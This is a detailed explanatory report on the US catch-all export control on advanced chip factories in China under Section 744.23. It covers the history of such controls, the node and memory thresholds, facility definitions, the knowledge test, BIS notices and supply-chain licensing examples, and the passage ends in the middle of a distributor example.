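# Catch-all export controls on advanced chip factories and the question of a public facility list

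## What is a catch-all export control, and why was one applied to chip factories?

A catch-all export control requires a seller to get a government licence because of what the buyer will do with the goods, even if neither the goods nor the buyer appears on any government list. The United States has used such controls since the early 1980s, at first to keep ordinary industrial goods out of nuclear weapons programmes. In October 2022 it applied one to factories in China that make advanced computer chips. Since then, a company that sells replacement valves to a Chinese chip factory has needed a licence if the factory makes advanced chips and the valves fall under US jurisdiction. The US government has named only some of these factories, so sellers have to identify the others themselves.

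### Licences and the reach of US rules

An export licence is a government document that permits a particular export transaction. About 95 percent of exported items don't need one, according to *U.S. Export Licenses*, a guide for businesses from the International Trade Administration. Sellers decide for themselves whether their product needs a licence, and the agency's *Export Controls* tells them to research the product's end use first.

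The State Department licenses arms exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the main agency for commercial goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis by the think tank CSIS. Much therefore depends on the checks that companies run themselves.

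The EAR cover only items that are "subject to the EAR", and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out which goods, software and technology qualify. The simplest grounds are location and origin. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is every US-origin item anywhere in the world. For example, an American pump in a Singapore warehouse is still subject to the EAR when a local dealer resells it to China.

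A foreign-made machine is also subject to the EAR if controlled US parts account for more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Cuba. For example, a $1 million Korean machine going to China is subject to the EAR if it contains $300,000 of controlled US parts, but $200,000 would not be enough under this test. BIS has abolished the minimum for some chipmaking machines, so a single US-origin chip inside can be enough to make them subject to the EAR.

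Foreign direct product rules reach even further. They place an item made abroad under the EAR, even if it contains no American parts, when its maker used specified US technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. In 2020 the first Trump administration used such a rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips that the Chinese company Huawei had designed. It could do so because TSMC relied heavily on US equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended this approach to foreign chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with US equipment. CSIS pointed out that this could conceivably cover every company's chipmaking equipment worldwide, although BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls.

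BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, but not every such item needs one. The more sensitive items have an entry on a control list and a classification number, the ECCN. The rest have the label EAR99. Nilsson (2000), then an export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, wrote in *"Catch All" Controls* that EAR99 goods made up over 95 percent of US exports. Nilsson added that catch-all controls mostly affect these goods and those that the United States controls without its allies.

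### Items, buyers and uses

BIS advises exporters to find out what they are exporting, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A licence requirement can depend on any of these facts, and the chip industry has examples of each.

Some export controls apply to listed items. In October 2022, BIS (2022) created a classification number, 3B090, for certain chipmaking machines and required a licence to send them to China, whoever the buyer was. One entry covered machines that fill tiny holes with cobalt or tungsten, leaving no gap larger than 3 nanometres in the metal. (A year later, BIS moved these machines to two older classification numbers.) A supplier can tell whether such a control applies by reading the machine's specifications.

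Other controls apply to listed buyers. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a licence, so a supplier has to check whether the buyer is on it. In April 2021 BIS added the chip developer Tianjin Phytium Information Technology and six other Chinese entities, saying they supported China's military modernisation or weapons programmes. Suppliers now need a licence to send Phytium anything subject to the EAR, even office supplies.

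The third kind of control depends on how an item will be used. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (Section 744.23) requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR when the seller knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a factory that makes advanced-node chips. The factory must be in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Advanced-node chips are logic or memory chips that pass certain technical thresholds. "Knows" legally includes being aware of a high probability.

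Suppose a firm sells ordinary EAR99 cleaning fluid to two chip factories, neither of which is on a list. Under this provision, the firm needs no licence to supply the factory that makes simple chips for car windows, but it needs one to supply the same fluid to the factory that makes advanced processors. The firm can tell whether it needs a licence only by finding out what each factory makes.

Some controls on use apply only to a set list of goods, so they are not catch-alls. The United States had used both kinds of control before it turned to chips.

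### From nuclear weapons to the Chinese military

Nilsson recalled that American officials noticed in the 1970s that foreign buyers could use common goods that needed no licence to make weapons of mass destruction, even though the US had one of the broadest export control systems in the world. In the early 1980s, the government responded by controlling exports for nuclear uses, whatever the goods.

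As the Cold War ended, the US government dropped licence requirements for many products. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Around the time of the Gulf War, US officials discovered that Iraq had been using low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. A catch-all control let the government keep most of the looser rules and still block exports for weapons production, such as a shipment of pumps to a nerve gas plant.

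In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which extended the nuclear approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It put 50 chemicals under worldwide control, required licences for exports that might contribute to such weapons, and set penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped spread them. The regulations followed in March 1991. According to a White House (1991) statement, they applied to exporters "when they know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign weapons programme.

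The chip rules keep both parts of that phrase, "know" and "informed." "Know" already included having reason to believe, and Nilsson admitted that this made the controls hard for exporters. The department gave them examples of warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. Nilsson traced "informed" to exporters' complaints that they did not know which users the government was worried about. In response, officials began writing to individual companies and publishing the names of some foreign entities. The request for a list is therefore nearly as old as the control. Other governments moved in the same direction. In 2002 the Australia Group, whose members coordinate chemical and biological export controls, became the first multilateral regime to adopt a catch-all provision, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

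BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) then extended catch-all controls from weapons of mass destruction to conventional armed forces. It required a licence for certain exports to China when the seller knew of a "military end-use". This was narrower than EPCI because it covered only specified goods. BIS had first proposed 47 classification numbers. After 57 public comments, totalling more than a thousand pages, it cut them to 31 full or partial ones in about 20 product areas, such as aircraft engines, lasers and inertial navigation. Exporters also objected to the knowledge test. Those who sold through distributors said they often lacked accurate information about where their products ended up, especially after a customer had built them into something else. BIS kept the test because, it said, exporters were familiar with it.

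In April 2020 BIS widened the rule again, extending it from military uses in China to military users there and adding more goods, including two classes of less advanced chipmaking and chip-inspection equipment (Federal Register, 2020). BIS warned that exporters would need to check Chinese customers more carefully because of China's "widespread civil-military integration". It also disclosed in the notice that it had been receiving only two or three licence applications a year under the military controls for China, Russia and Venezuela together, which it attributed to the likelihood of refusal. If that is right, the number of applications is a poor guide to how much trade such a control prevents, because companies that expect a refusal do not apply.

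### How chips are made and who supplies the makers

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its machines lay down thin films of material on the wafer, print patterns on them with light (lithography), etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, implant charged atoms, clean the surface and measure the result. In this stage, called the front end, they repeat the cycle through hundreds of steps until each wafer carries many finished circuits. In the back end, workers and machines cut up the wafer, put the chips into protective packages and test them, often at another site and for another company. Section 744.23 does not cover back-end steps that leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

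The chip industry groups its manufacturing processes into technology nodes, with names such as 28 nanometres (nm) or 7 nm. The number once corresponded to the size of a feature on the chip, but now it mostly marks a generation. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Three types of chip matter for the US rules. Logic chips do the computing, and include the processors that run artificial intelligence (AI). DRAM is a computer's working memory, and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND is the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, and keeps its contents without power.

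Few of the companies that supply a fab deal with it directly. The most visible suppliers are the toolmakers. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Ball (2025) named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as the American makers of tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement. A toolmaker buys vacuum pumps, power supplies and wafer-handling robots from other firms, which buy valves, seals and circuit boards from still others. Gases, chemicals and spare parts come by separate routes, often through distributors. A seal manufacturer in Ohio may be four sales away from the fab and not know which fab will use its product. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the American chipmakers' lobby, told BIS that the October 2022 rules affected tens of millions of separate components, materials, programs and technologies. The association had an interest in giving a large number, and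 its count covers the whole package of rules, but even a much smaller number would be far too many to judge one at a time.

### The reasons for the October 2022 rules

BIS gave China's military modernisation as its main reason and also cited human rights. In the October 2022 rule, it argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also pointed to China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) repeated these purposes and linked them to fabs, because making advanced chips at home is another way to get them. A ban on selling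 the chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own.

The US government has since loosened its policy on the chips themselves. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The control on fabs was still in the regulations in autumn 2026.

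The older catch-alls could have covered a shipment to a Chinese fab, but only if the seller knew of a link to a weapon or an army. BIS thought this condition had become much less effective. Under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers separating the defence sector from civilian research and industry, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which goods are for military use. BIS made this argument about the part of the rule that restricts the work of US citizens and companies, but it applies equally to goods. The new rule bases the test on the fab instead of the weapon, so it can apply even if the seller doesn't know who will buy the finished chips. It also covers a fab that makes only advanced processors for phones.

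Applying a catch-all control to commercial chip fabs was a big step, because they are lawful businesses with mostly civilian customers, whereas nobody disputes that a nerve gas plant is a proper target. One commenter told BIS that no American ally had informed its citizens that helping advanced chip production in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS kept that premise, but replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it had adjusted its restrictions on US persons to avoid hampering their work for American and allied companies. Whether the control is justified depends a good deal on how easily the Chinese military can get chips from a civilian fab, and BIS's argument on that point relied mainly on China's stated policy.

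### Why BIS regulated the use

Some chipmaking machines are useful only for advanced chips, and BIS could list those and require a licence to ship them anywhere in China. It chose a use-based control because many more are "node-agnostic", CSIS's term for tools that a fab can use for both old and new chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS quotes, argued that most of the deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement tools in a 7 nm process could plausibly serve a 28 nm process as well. Even light-based printing machines are hard to separate this way, since SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced 7 nm chips on an older type by printing each layer in several passes. A technical dividing line is even harder to imagine for gases, valves and pump oil.

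BIS could have allowed all exports of goods like these, blocked them all, or restricted them depending on the fab. Allowing them all would have defeated the purpose of the controls. A complete block would have cut off fabs that make simple chips for cars and household appliances, and American firms would have lost a lot of revenue. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, China provided 36 percent of US chip revenue in 2021 and was the largest market for chipmaking equipment. BIS chose the third option, which it called a "scalpel approach" meant to interfere with commercial trade no more than security required. CSIS also lists protecting the revenue American firms earn from less advanced technology among the policy's main aims.

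In October 2022, BIS estimated that the new provisions on chip fabs and Chinese toolmaking would bring in only 25 extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. As with the military rule, few applications need not mean a small effect, because BIS also announced that it would presume against approving them.

BIS acknowledged in 2024 that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". The fab control also relied on sellers to judge what a fab makes, often with only the buyer's word to go on. CSIS judged it the strictest part of the October 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources told CSIS researchers that SMIC, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and other Chinese firms had kept acquiring American equipment and components through shell companies and partner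 firms that deceived the exporters.

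## Which factories does the US rule cover?

Section 744.23 applies to any "facility" in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo where "production" of "advanced-node integrated circuits" occurs. A factory that fits this description is a covered fab, whether or not the US government has examined it. The rule sets no minimum quantity, so a fab that makes mostly simple chips and a few advanced ones is covered. BIS has defined or explained each of the quoted terms, and it has changed the test for one type of memory chip twice.

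### Logic chips and storage memory

A logic chip is advanced if it has nonplanar transistors or is made at a technology node of 16/14 nm or less. A NAND chip is advanced if it has 128 layers or more. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) gave both thresholds in its summary of the December 2024 amendments, which changed only the test for DRAM.

A transistor is an electrical switch. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat strip at the surface of the silicon, and a control electrode called the gate sits on top. In the most common nonplanar design, the strip stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around it, which gives the gate better control and lets designers shrink the switch further. The rule treats a chip with nonplanar transistors as advanced, whatever its maker calls the process. Intel's 22 nm process, announced in 2011, already used them, so a Chinese fab with a similar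 process would be covered even though 22 nm is well above the rule's 16 nm threshold. A fab that made planar transistors on a 20 nm process would not be covered.

NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, and the rule sets its threshold at 128 layers. One commenter told BIS that there seemed to be no security reason to restrict NAND fabs, because such memory is widely available and the rule would shift sales to competitors in allied countries. BIS replied that it had chosen the threshold to separate memory that anyone can easily buy from memory that raises security concerns, but it did not explain why the number should be 128. Because the threshold is fixed, the rule will cover a growing share of NAND factories as the industry adds layers.

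### What "technology node" means

A threshold in nanometres is hard to apply because node names no longer give the size of a feature. A commenter told BIS that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and that techniques such as double patterning let machines intended for larger features make smaller ones. BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it tied the term to the 2016 edition of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, an industry forecast of chip technology. Under the rule, a technology node is the "Node Range" figure for logic chips in the roadmap's "More Moore" white paper.

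The threshold has two numbers, 16/14, because manufacturers named roughly the same generation differently. TSMC called its version 16 nm, and Samsung called its own 14 nm. Because the roadmap is the reference, a fab can't escape the rule by renaming a 14 nm process "18 nm". The roadmap is less useful for a process that mixes features of two generations, such as older transistors with finer wiring. The transistor test settles many of these cases, since the industry generally switched to transistors with fins at about this generation.

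### Why BIS changed the DRAM test

The original test for DRAM was a production node of "18 nanometer half-pitch or less". Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. BIS added a method for calculating half-pitch in October 2023, after a commenter asked for one. In December 2024 it replaced half-pitch with physical measurements of the chip, which it revised in January 2025. BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides for exporters, gives all the versions. Under each version, meeting any one criterion is enough.

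| Rule | A DRAM chip is advanced if it has | A 16-gigabit die of 70 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Depends on the half-pitch |
| December 2024 | a cell area below 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Not advanced on density |
| January 2025 | a cell area below 0.0026 µm², a density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die | Advanced on density |

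The last column follows from a division. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. If it stores 16 gigabits in 70 mm², its density is 16 ÷ 70, or about 0.23 gigabits per mm². That is above the current limit of 0.20 but below the December 2024 limit of 0.288. A 16-gigabit die has to measure at least 80 mm² to stay within the current limit, whereas about 56 mm² was enough under the December limit.

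BIS made both changes because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies. In the December rule, BIS said that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need. Its slides list the December thresholds alongside HBM3, which BIS does not let companies freely sell to China, and the January thresholds alongside the older HBM2, which companies may export there for certain uses. Apparently BIS had realised that a Chinese fab could stay just outside the December thresholds and still make memory as good as HBM3.

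The third criterion targets HBM directly. A through-silicon via is a vertical electrical connection that passes through the die, and HBM makers use thousands of them to join the dies in a stack. BIS said it needed another parameter to distinguish HBM2 production from that of other DRAM. The criterion counts vias whether or not the fab has filled them with metal, so a fab can't avoid the limit by etching the holes and leaving another plant to fill them.

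In the usual DRAM layout, a memory cell takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch, which allows a rough estimate of how far the January change moved the threshold. At a half-pitch of 18 nm, the cell area is 0.0019 µm², so the December cell-area test was close to a restatement of the old one. The January limit of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, which is an older technology. BIS's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) listed the January change among "technical corrections". That label understates the change, since BIS acknowledges in its own slides that it extended the controls to DRAM factories that the December definition had left out.

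Suppliers had little time to adjust. They had to comply with the December definition from 31 December 2024 and with the January rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from 31 January 2025. A supplier that checked a DRAM customer over the new year and found it outside the rule might have had to stop shipping within weeks, even though the factory had not changed.

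The density test also depends on which area the supplier uses. BIS's *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), a presentation on the December amendments, included a note that based density on the footprint of the finished package or stack. By that method, the 16-gigabit die in the example would have a density of only 0.16 in a 100 mm² package, below even the January limit. (The note gives capacity in gigabytes, presumably by mistake, since the limit is in gigabits.) Two careful suppliers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chip if one used the die's area and the other the package's.

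BIS amended the EAR's definitions again in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule is mainly about data centres that sell remote computing power to Chinese companies, but it also tightened the checks on factories that export advanced logic chips. BIS's summary mentions no change to the meaning of "advanced-node" or "facility", and neither does the list of main changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The January 2025 thresholds therefore appear to remain in force.

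### Buildings, campuses and research lines

The EAR define a facility as a building or outdoor area used for a particular purpose. BIS concluded in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) that each building is a separate facility. The rule can therefore cover some of a company's factories and not others.

The original rule referred to a "semiconductor fabrication facility", which some companies took to mean only the clean room or the production floor. In October 2023 BIS changed the wording to a facility where "production" occurs, to include places where engineers prepare a product for manufacture or carry out the early manufacturing steps. The new wording also covers development work, such as testing an improved process, if it takes place in a building that makes advanced chips.

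The fab provision does not cover buildings used only for development. BIS said that including them could catch offices that design chips for consumer products. For example, a Shanghai office that designs a phone processor and sends the files to a factory in Taiwan is not a covered fab. BIS does count research fabs that make advanced chips, even if they do not manufacture in volume.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a research line that makes only prototypes. The EAR define "development" as everything before serial production, including prototypes and pilot production, so such a line might seem to fall outside the rule. In BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), a company asked about a research site that could not produce in series and did not intend to sell its chips. BIS gave no general answer and encouraged the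 company to apply for an advisory opinion, a written reply about its particular case. This gap is significant because a new manufacturing process usually starts on such a line.

### A site with an old line and an advanced line

Suppose a Chinese company runs 28 nm and 14 nm logic lines on the same site, and an American firm sells it pump oil for the 28 nm line. The licence requirement depends on whether the two lines are in the same building.

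If both lines are in one building, the firm needs a licence even if the oil never goes near the 14 nm line. BIS said that one restricted line brings the whole building under the control. The wording of Section 744.23 leads to the same result, because it covers oil that will help make chips of any kind at a facility that produces advanced ones.

If the lines are in separate buildings, the 28 nm building is not a covered fab. When the buildings share an address or belong to the same legal entity, BIS still expects the supplier to do enough checking to ensure that the goods are only for the unrestricted building. This checking is easier for a machine bolted to the floor than for drums of oil in a shared warehouse.

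In December 2024, BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 27, for a customer whose facility is connected to one that makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two buildings as a single facility unless the supplier obtains an advisory opinion that resolves the matter. The slides don't define "connected", but a bridge that carries wafers between two clean rooms would be an obvious case. Suppliers that had been serving the older building without a licence would then need one, or a favourable opinion from BIS.

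The building test is a compromise that restricts some supplies for simple chips but allows goods into a building next door to an advanced fab. A commenter warned BIS that some Chinese chipmakers might resell equipment, or even a whole production line, to companies that make military products. BIS acknowledged that transfers inside China were a concern, but pointed out that they can require a licence and that equipment suppliers typically have staff on site. On-site staff are a weaker safeguard for valves and chemicals, whose suppliers often have no one there.

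A fab may also become covered after it receives equipment. Say a toolmaker ships an etching machine to a 28 nm fab in 2025, and in 2027 the owner converts the line to 14 nm. BIS applies the rule to what the supplier knows "at the time of export, reexport, or transfer", so the upgrade does not make the original shipment unlawful. New shipments for chip production at that building would need a licence, even if they are for equipment the toolmaker supplied without one. The Chinese owner may need a licence too, because the EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a country as a transfer.

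The toolmaker would be in a different position if it had known about the upgrade in 2025. The regulation refers to a facility where advanced production "occurs", which suggests only current production counts. But when BIS answered a question about suppliers who cannot tell what a fab makes, it asked whether the chips "are or will be" advanced. On that reading, a supplier can't ignore a customer's plans to make advanced chips, even if production is a year away.

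### Countries

Whether the rule covers a fab depends on the fab's location, not the owner's nationality. The rule covers a Korean company's advanced fab in China, although BIS is more willing to license supplies to it. It does not cover a Chinese company's fab in Malaysia, at least under this provision.

The October 2022 rule originally applied only to China. BIS treats Hong Kong the same way as mainland China for these controls, and it added Macau in January 2023 because goods could be diverted from there to the mainland. In October 2023 it extended the rule to all of Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which does not include Taiwan.

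BIS announced that it had extended its equipment controls to 21 countries besides China and Macau, but a reader pointed out that the list had 22 besides China. BIS replied that Cyprus was still on its list, although the State Department had suspended the embargo on Cyprus. Where the two agencies' lists differ, the State Department's prevails. In practice, the rule mainly affects China, because few of the other countries have much of a chip industry.

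### Packaging, testing and other exclusions

This provision does not cover a plant that only packages finished 7 nm processors, because it excludes back-end steps that do not alter a chip's technology level. BIS first said this in its January 2023 FAQs and wrote it into the regulation that October.

The exclusion also helps suppliers whose equipment goes into a covered fab. A maker of test equipment had complained to BIS that it needed a licence because of where its machines would be installed, although they had no effect on how advanced the chips were. BIS agreed to the exclusion, but it rejected another commenter's argument that testing is a use of the chip rather than part of production, because the EAR's definition of production specifically includes testing.

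Whether the exclusion covers a testing machine therefore depends on the purpose of the test. The exclusion does not cover a machine that checks the thickness of a metal layer, because that check helps the fab run its front-end process. A machine that tests finished chips before the company ships them qualifies for the exclusion, as long as the company uses it only in back-end steps that leave the technology level unchanged.

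Advanced packaging is harder to classify because manufacturers now also use this stage to stack dies and join them with dense vertical connections. Section 744.23 does not define "technology level", so one could argue that stacking leaves it unchanged because each die is as advanced as before. However, the December 2024 note on DRAM measured the density of the whole package or stack. Four ordinary 8-gigabit dies of 60 mm² each have a density of 0.13 gigabits per mm², which is below the current limit. If a plant stacks them in a 100 mm² package, the density by that method is 0.32. Read literally, the note would mean that the plant had turned four simple chips into an advanced one. BIS probably did not intend this for ordinary memory, but the result makes more sense for HBM, whose value comes from stacking. BIS invites companies unsure whether a step alters the technology level to request an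 advisory opinion.

Some factories use similar equipment but fall outside the fab provision because they don't make integrated circuits. BIS confirmed that the provision generally does not cover the production of solar cells, batteries or basic silicon wafers. Chinese factories that make chipmaking machines come under a separate paragraph of Section 744.23 that applies only to goods on the control list. If the customer has a Footnote 5 mark on the Entity List, which BIS gives to companies tied to advanced chip production, the supplier has to follow that list's licence requirements instead of the fab provision.

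## When does a shipment to an unlisted factory need a licence?

Under paragraph (a)(2) of Section 744.23, as the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes it, the need for a licence depends on what the fab makes, how the goods are classified and what the seller knows about the fab. Two suppliers can therefore sell identical goods to the same fab, and only one of them may need a licence. The paragraph's requirements apply in addition to any licence that an item already needs because of its entry on the control list.

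### What the supplier knows and what it is selling

A supplier needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that a covered fab will use the item to develop or make chips. This includes EAR99 goods such as ordinary solvent or pump oil, even if every fab uses them. The rule does not cover goods that don't help develop or make chips, such as American ovens for the staff canteen, although these would need a licence if the fab's owner were on the Entity List under the usual terms.

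Often the supplier knows that a Chinese fab will make chips with its goods, but not whether those chips are advanced. The unknown-node provision, paragraph (a)(2)(ii), covers this case but applies to a much smaller range of goods. It covers four of the five product groups in Category 3 (electronics) of the US control list: production and test equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). These groups include chipmaking machines, their specially designed parts and certain chipmaking materials. The provision doesn't cover Category 3's finished equipment and components (group A), EAR99 goods, or goods from other categories, such as a vacuum pump listed in Category 2.

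Group B includes photomasks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine prints circuits on a wafer. In comments on the October 2022 rule, a company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that masks were not equipment. BIS replied that they were, and that a mask subject to the EAR could need a licence if it was going to an advanced fab or to one whose node the supplier did not know. Suppliers can normally classify their own goods, and in October 2023 BIS changed "classified" to "specified" in the unknown-node provision so that nobody would think they had to request a formal ruling first.

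If the supplier knows that the fab makes only older chips, paragraph (a)(2) does not apply to any goods it ships there. BIS confirmed this for two large classes of less advanced chipmaking equipment, 3B991 and 3B992, which generally need no licence for China. Other controls may still apply, for example if the customer is a military end user.

| What the supplier knows about a fab in China | Item in Category 3, groups B to E | Any other item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 |
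|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced-node chips | Licence | Licence |
| It makes chips, but the node is unknown | Licence | No licence under this paragraph |
| It makes only older chips | No licence under this paragraph | No licence under this paragraph |

If a seller doesn't know what chips a fab makes, the rules treat a sale of Category 3B parts as if the seller knew the fab made advanced chips, and a sale of EAR99 goods as if the seller knew it made only older ones.

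One of BIS's answers from October 2023 is hard to reconcile with this table. BIS wrote that an unknown node was "the only situation" in which the catch-all requirement would apply, and that the other controls in the section had specific product scopes. But the regulation covers "any items subject to the EAR" when the supplier knows that the fab is advanced. An EAR99 supplier would be unwise to rely on BIS's answer.

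Paragraph (a)(2) also covers chip design software and related technology. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the customer will use them to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China or another embargoed country. This requirement depends on where the chip is made, so it does not cover software for a Shanghai design office that has its advanced chips made in Taiwan.

### What counts as knowledge

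Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

Suppose a firm sells EAR99 pump oil to a Chinese fab, and the firm's sales engineer sees that the fab is advertising jobs in "14 nm volume production". If the firm keeps shipping and asks no questions, BIS could later cite the advertisement as evidence that the firm knew the fab made advanced chips, even though the advertisement does not prove that it does.

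A commenter asked whether a certificate from the customer would be enough under a related provision, which covers chipmaking equipment but uses the same test of knowledge. BIS replied that a certificate was good practice but was not enough by itself. The exporter has to evaluate everything it learns in the normal course of business. BIS also warned exporters that "self-blinding", which means arranging not to find out, would itself violate the EAR.

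The warning also applies to senior managers. Another commenter asked whether BIS would presume that American executives had facilitated a restricted sale they knew nothing about. BIS said it would judge each case on its facts and consider what the executive "knew or should have known". A company may therefore violate the rules if it keeps the usual sales reports from its chief executive to avoid a licence requirement.

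The knowledge test is harder to apply to the unknown-node provision, because a supplier avoids the licence requirement by knowing that the fab makes only older chips. A 3B supplier who is nearly certain of this can reasonably claim to know it, but one who thinks it 60 percent likely probably can't. The EAR attach no percentage to "high probability", so a supplier between these two has to make a judgement that BIS may later dispute.

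The two tests also give suppliers different incentives to investigate customers. A 3B supplier benefits from finding out that a customer makes only older chips, because it can then ship without a licence. An EAR99 supplier can ship by default, so further research can only lose it the sale. The ban on self-blinding limits how far it can avoid learning about a customer, but a firm that sees no warning signs need not investigate every customer as thoroughly as a 3B supplier would.

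One commenter told BIS that most companies shipping the relevant Category 3 goods would be unable to tell whether the final customer was a prohibited fab. BIS acknowledged that the provision might be difficult for some of them but considered it important for national security. It expected the provision to affect Chinese companies less if they were open about their capabilities. This gives a fab with only older lines a reason to be open, but a fab with an advanced line has reason to hide it, because a supplier who knows about the line needs a licence even for EAR99 goods.

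### Notices from BIS

BIS can also remove the uncertainty by telling a supplier that a particular sale needs a licence. Under paragraph (b) of Section 744.23, it may do this through an "is-informed" notice, either given to an individual firm or published as an amendment to the regulations. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration may issue a notice to an individual firm or direct someone else to do so. BIS must follow an oral notice with a signed written one within two working days.

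BIS can send a supplier a notice if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will go to a prohibited use or be diverted to one. It doesn't have to show that the supplier knows what the fab makes, or even that the fab makes advanced chips. A supplier who has checked a customer carefully and concluded that it makes only 28 nm chips still needs a licence after receiving a notice about that customer.

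A notice to one firm does not directly bind another. Suppose two toolmakers sell cleaning machines to the same fab, and BIS sends a notice to only one of them. That firm must apply for a licence, while its competitor may keep shipping if it has good reason to believe that the fab makes only older chips. If the competitor hears about the notice, it has a new fact to consider, although the notice shows only that BIS saw a risk.

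The competitor can't treat BIS's silence as approval, because under the regulation the absence of a notice does not excuse anyone from the licence requirements in paragraph (a). Without this clause, a supplier who knew its customer made 7 nm processors could argue that BIS had never told it to stop. The clause also means that notices can't serve as a complete list, since a supplier without a letter doesn't know whether BIS has examined the fab and found no problem or has never looked at it.

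### Suppliers several sales away from the fab

One commenter asked BIS how far back along the supply chain the licence requirement went. In the commenter's example, a company exports a component, a foreign manufacturer builds it into a product, another manufacturer uses that product to make something else, and a covered fab uses the result to make chips.

An exporter needs a licence for the original shipment if it knows at the time of export that the item is "ultimately destined" for a prohibited use. This applies even if the shipment is going to an allied country, and BIS set no limit on the number of steps before the item reaches that use.

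One commenter described to BIS a US component that a foreign toolmaker would build into a machine not subject to the EAR and then send to China. BIS replied that building the component into a foreign product made no difference, because the exporter could know where the component was going "either in its original form" or as part of something else. BIS also said it would need more information to say whether a machine for a Chinese chipmaker was destined for a prohibited use under the fab provision.

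Suppose a US firm sells a $20,000 valve assembly to a Japanese toolmaker, knowing that it is for a $1 million etching machine that a covered Chinese fab has ordered. The assembly is only 2 percent of the machine's value, well below the minimum-content rule's usual 25 percent threshold, so it may not make the machine subject to the EAR. The US firm still needs a licence to ship the assembly to Japan. If it ships without one, the toolmaker is affected too, because BIS said that a later party can't rely on the minimum-content rule for an item that was part of an EAR violation.

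In practice, the knowledge test greatly limits this obligation. An Ohio company that makes EAR99 seals may know that its Japanese customer sells some machines to China, but not which machines will contain its seals or which fabs will buy those machines. It doesn't need a licence merely because one of those fabs might be advanced. It may need one if the customer orders a batch of seals and names the fab they are for.

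The same commenter asked whether every US component sent to a manufacturer would need a licence if only a small, unknown share of the manufacturer's output went to covered fabs. BIS repeated the knowledge test and gave no percentage. It gave a much stricter answer about distributors of Category 3 goods.

A distributor may know that some of its customers make older chips but be unable to trace every unit. BIS said that such a distributor needs a licence "to ship 100% of the items" unless it can determine which ones will not be used to develop or make chips in China or Macau. If it can't, the requirement covers even units that would have needed no licence if shipped separately.

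### A distributor with 1,000 parts

Suppose an American distributor wants to ship 1,000 parts to China that are specially designed for chipmaking machines. The parts are classified as 3B991 and would not otherwise need a licence. A fab that the distributor knows makes only older chips has ordered 600, and a solar-cell maker has ordered 150. A local dealer wants the other 250 for Chinese chipmakers it has not identified.

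If the distributor ships the three lots separately, only the 250 parts for the unidentified chipmakers need a licence. The 600 are for a known older-chip fab, and the 150 are outside the fab provision because solar cells are not integrated circuits.

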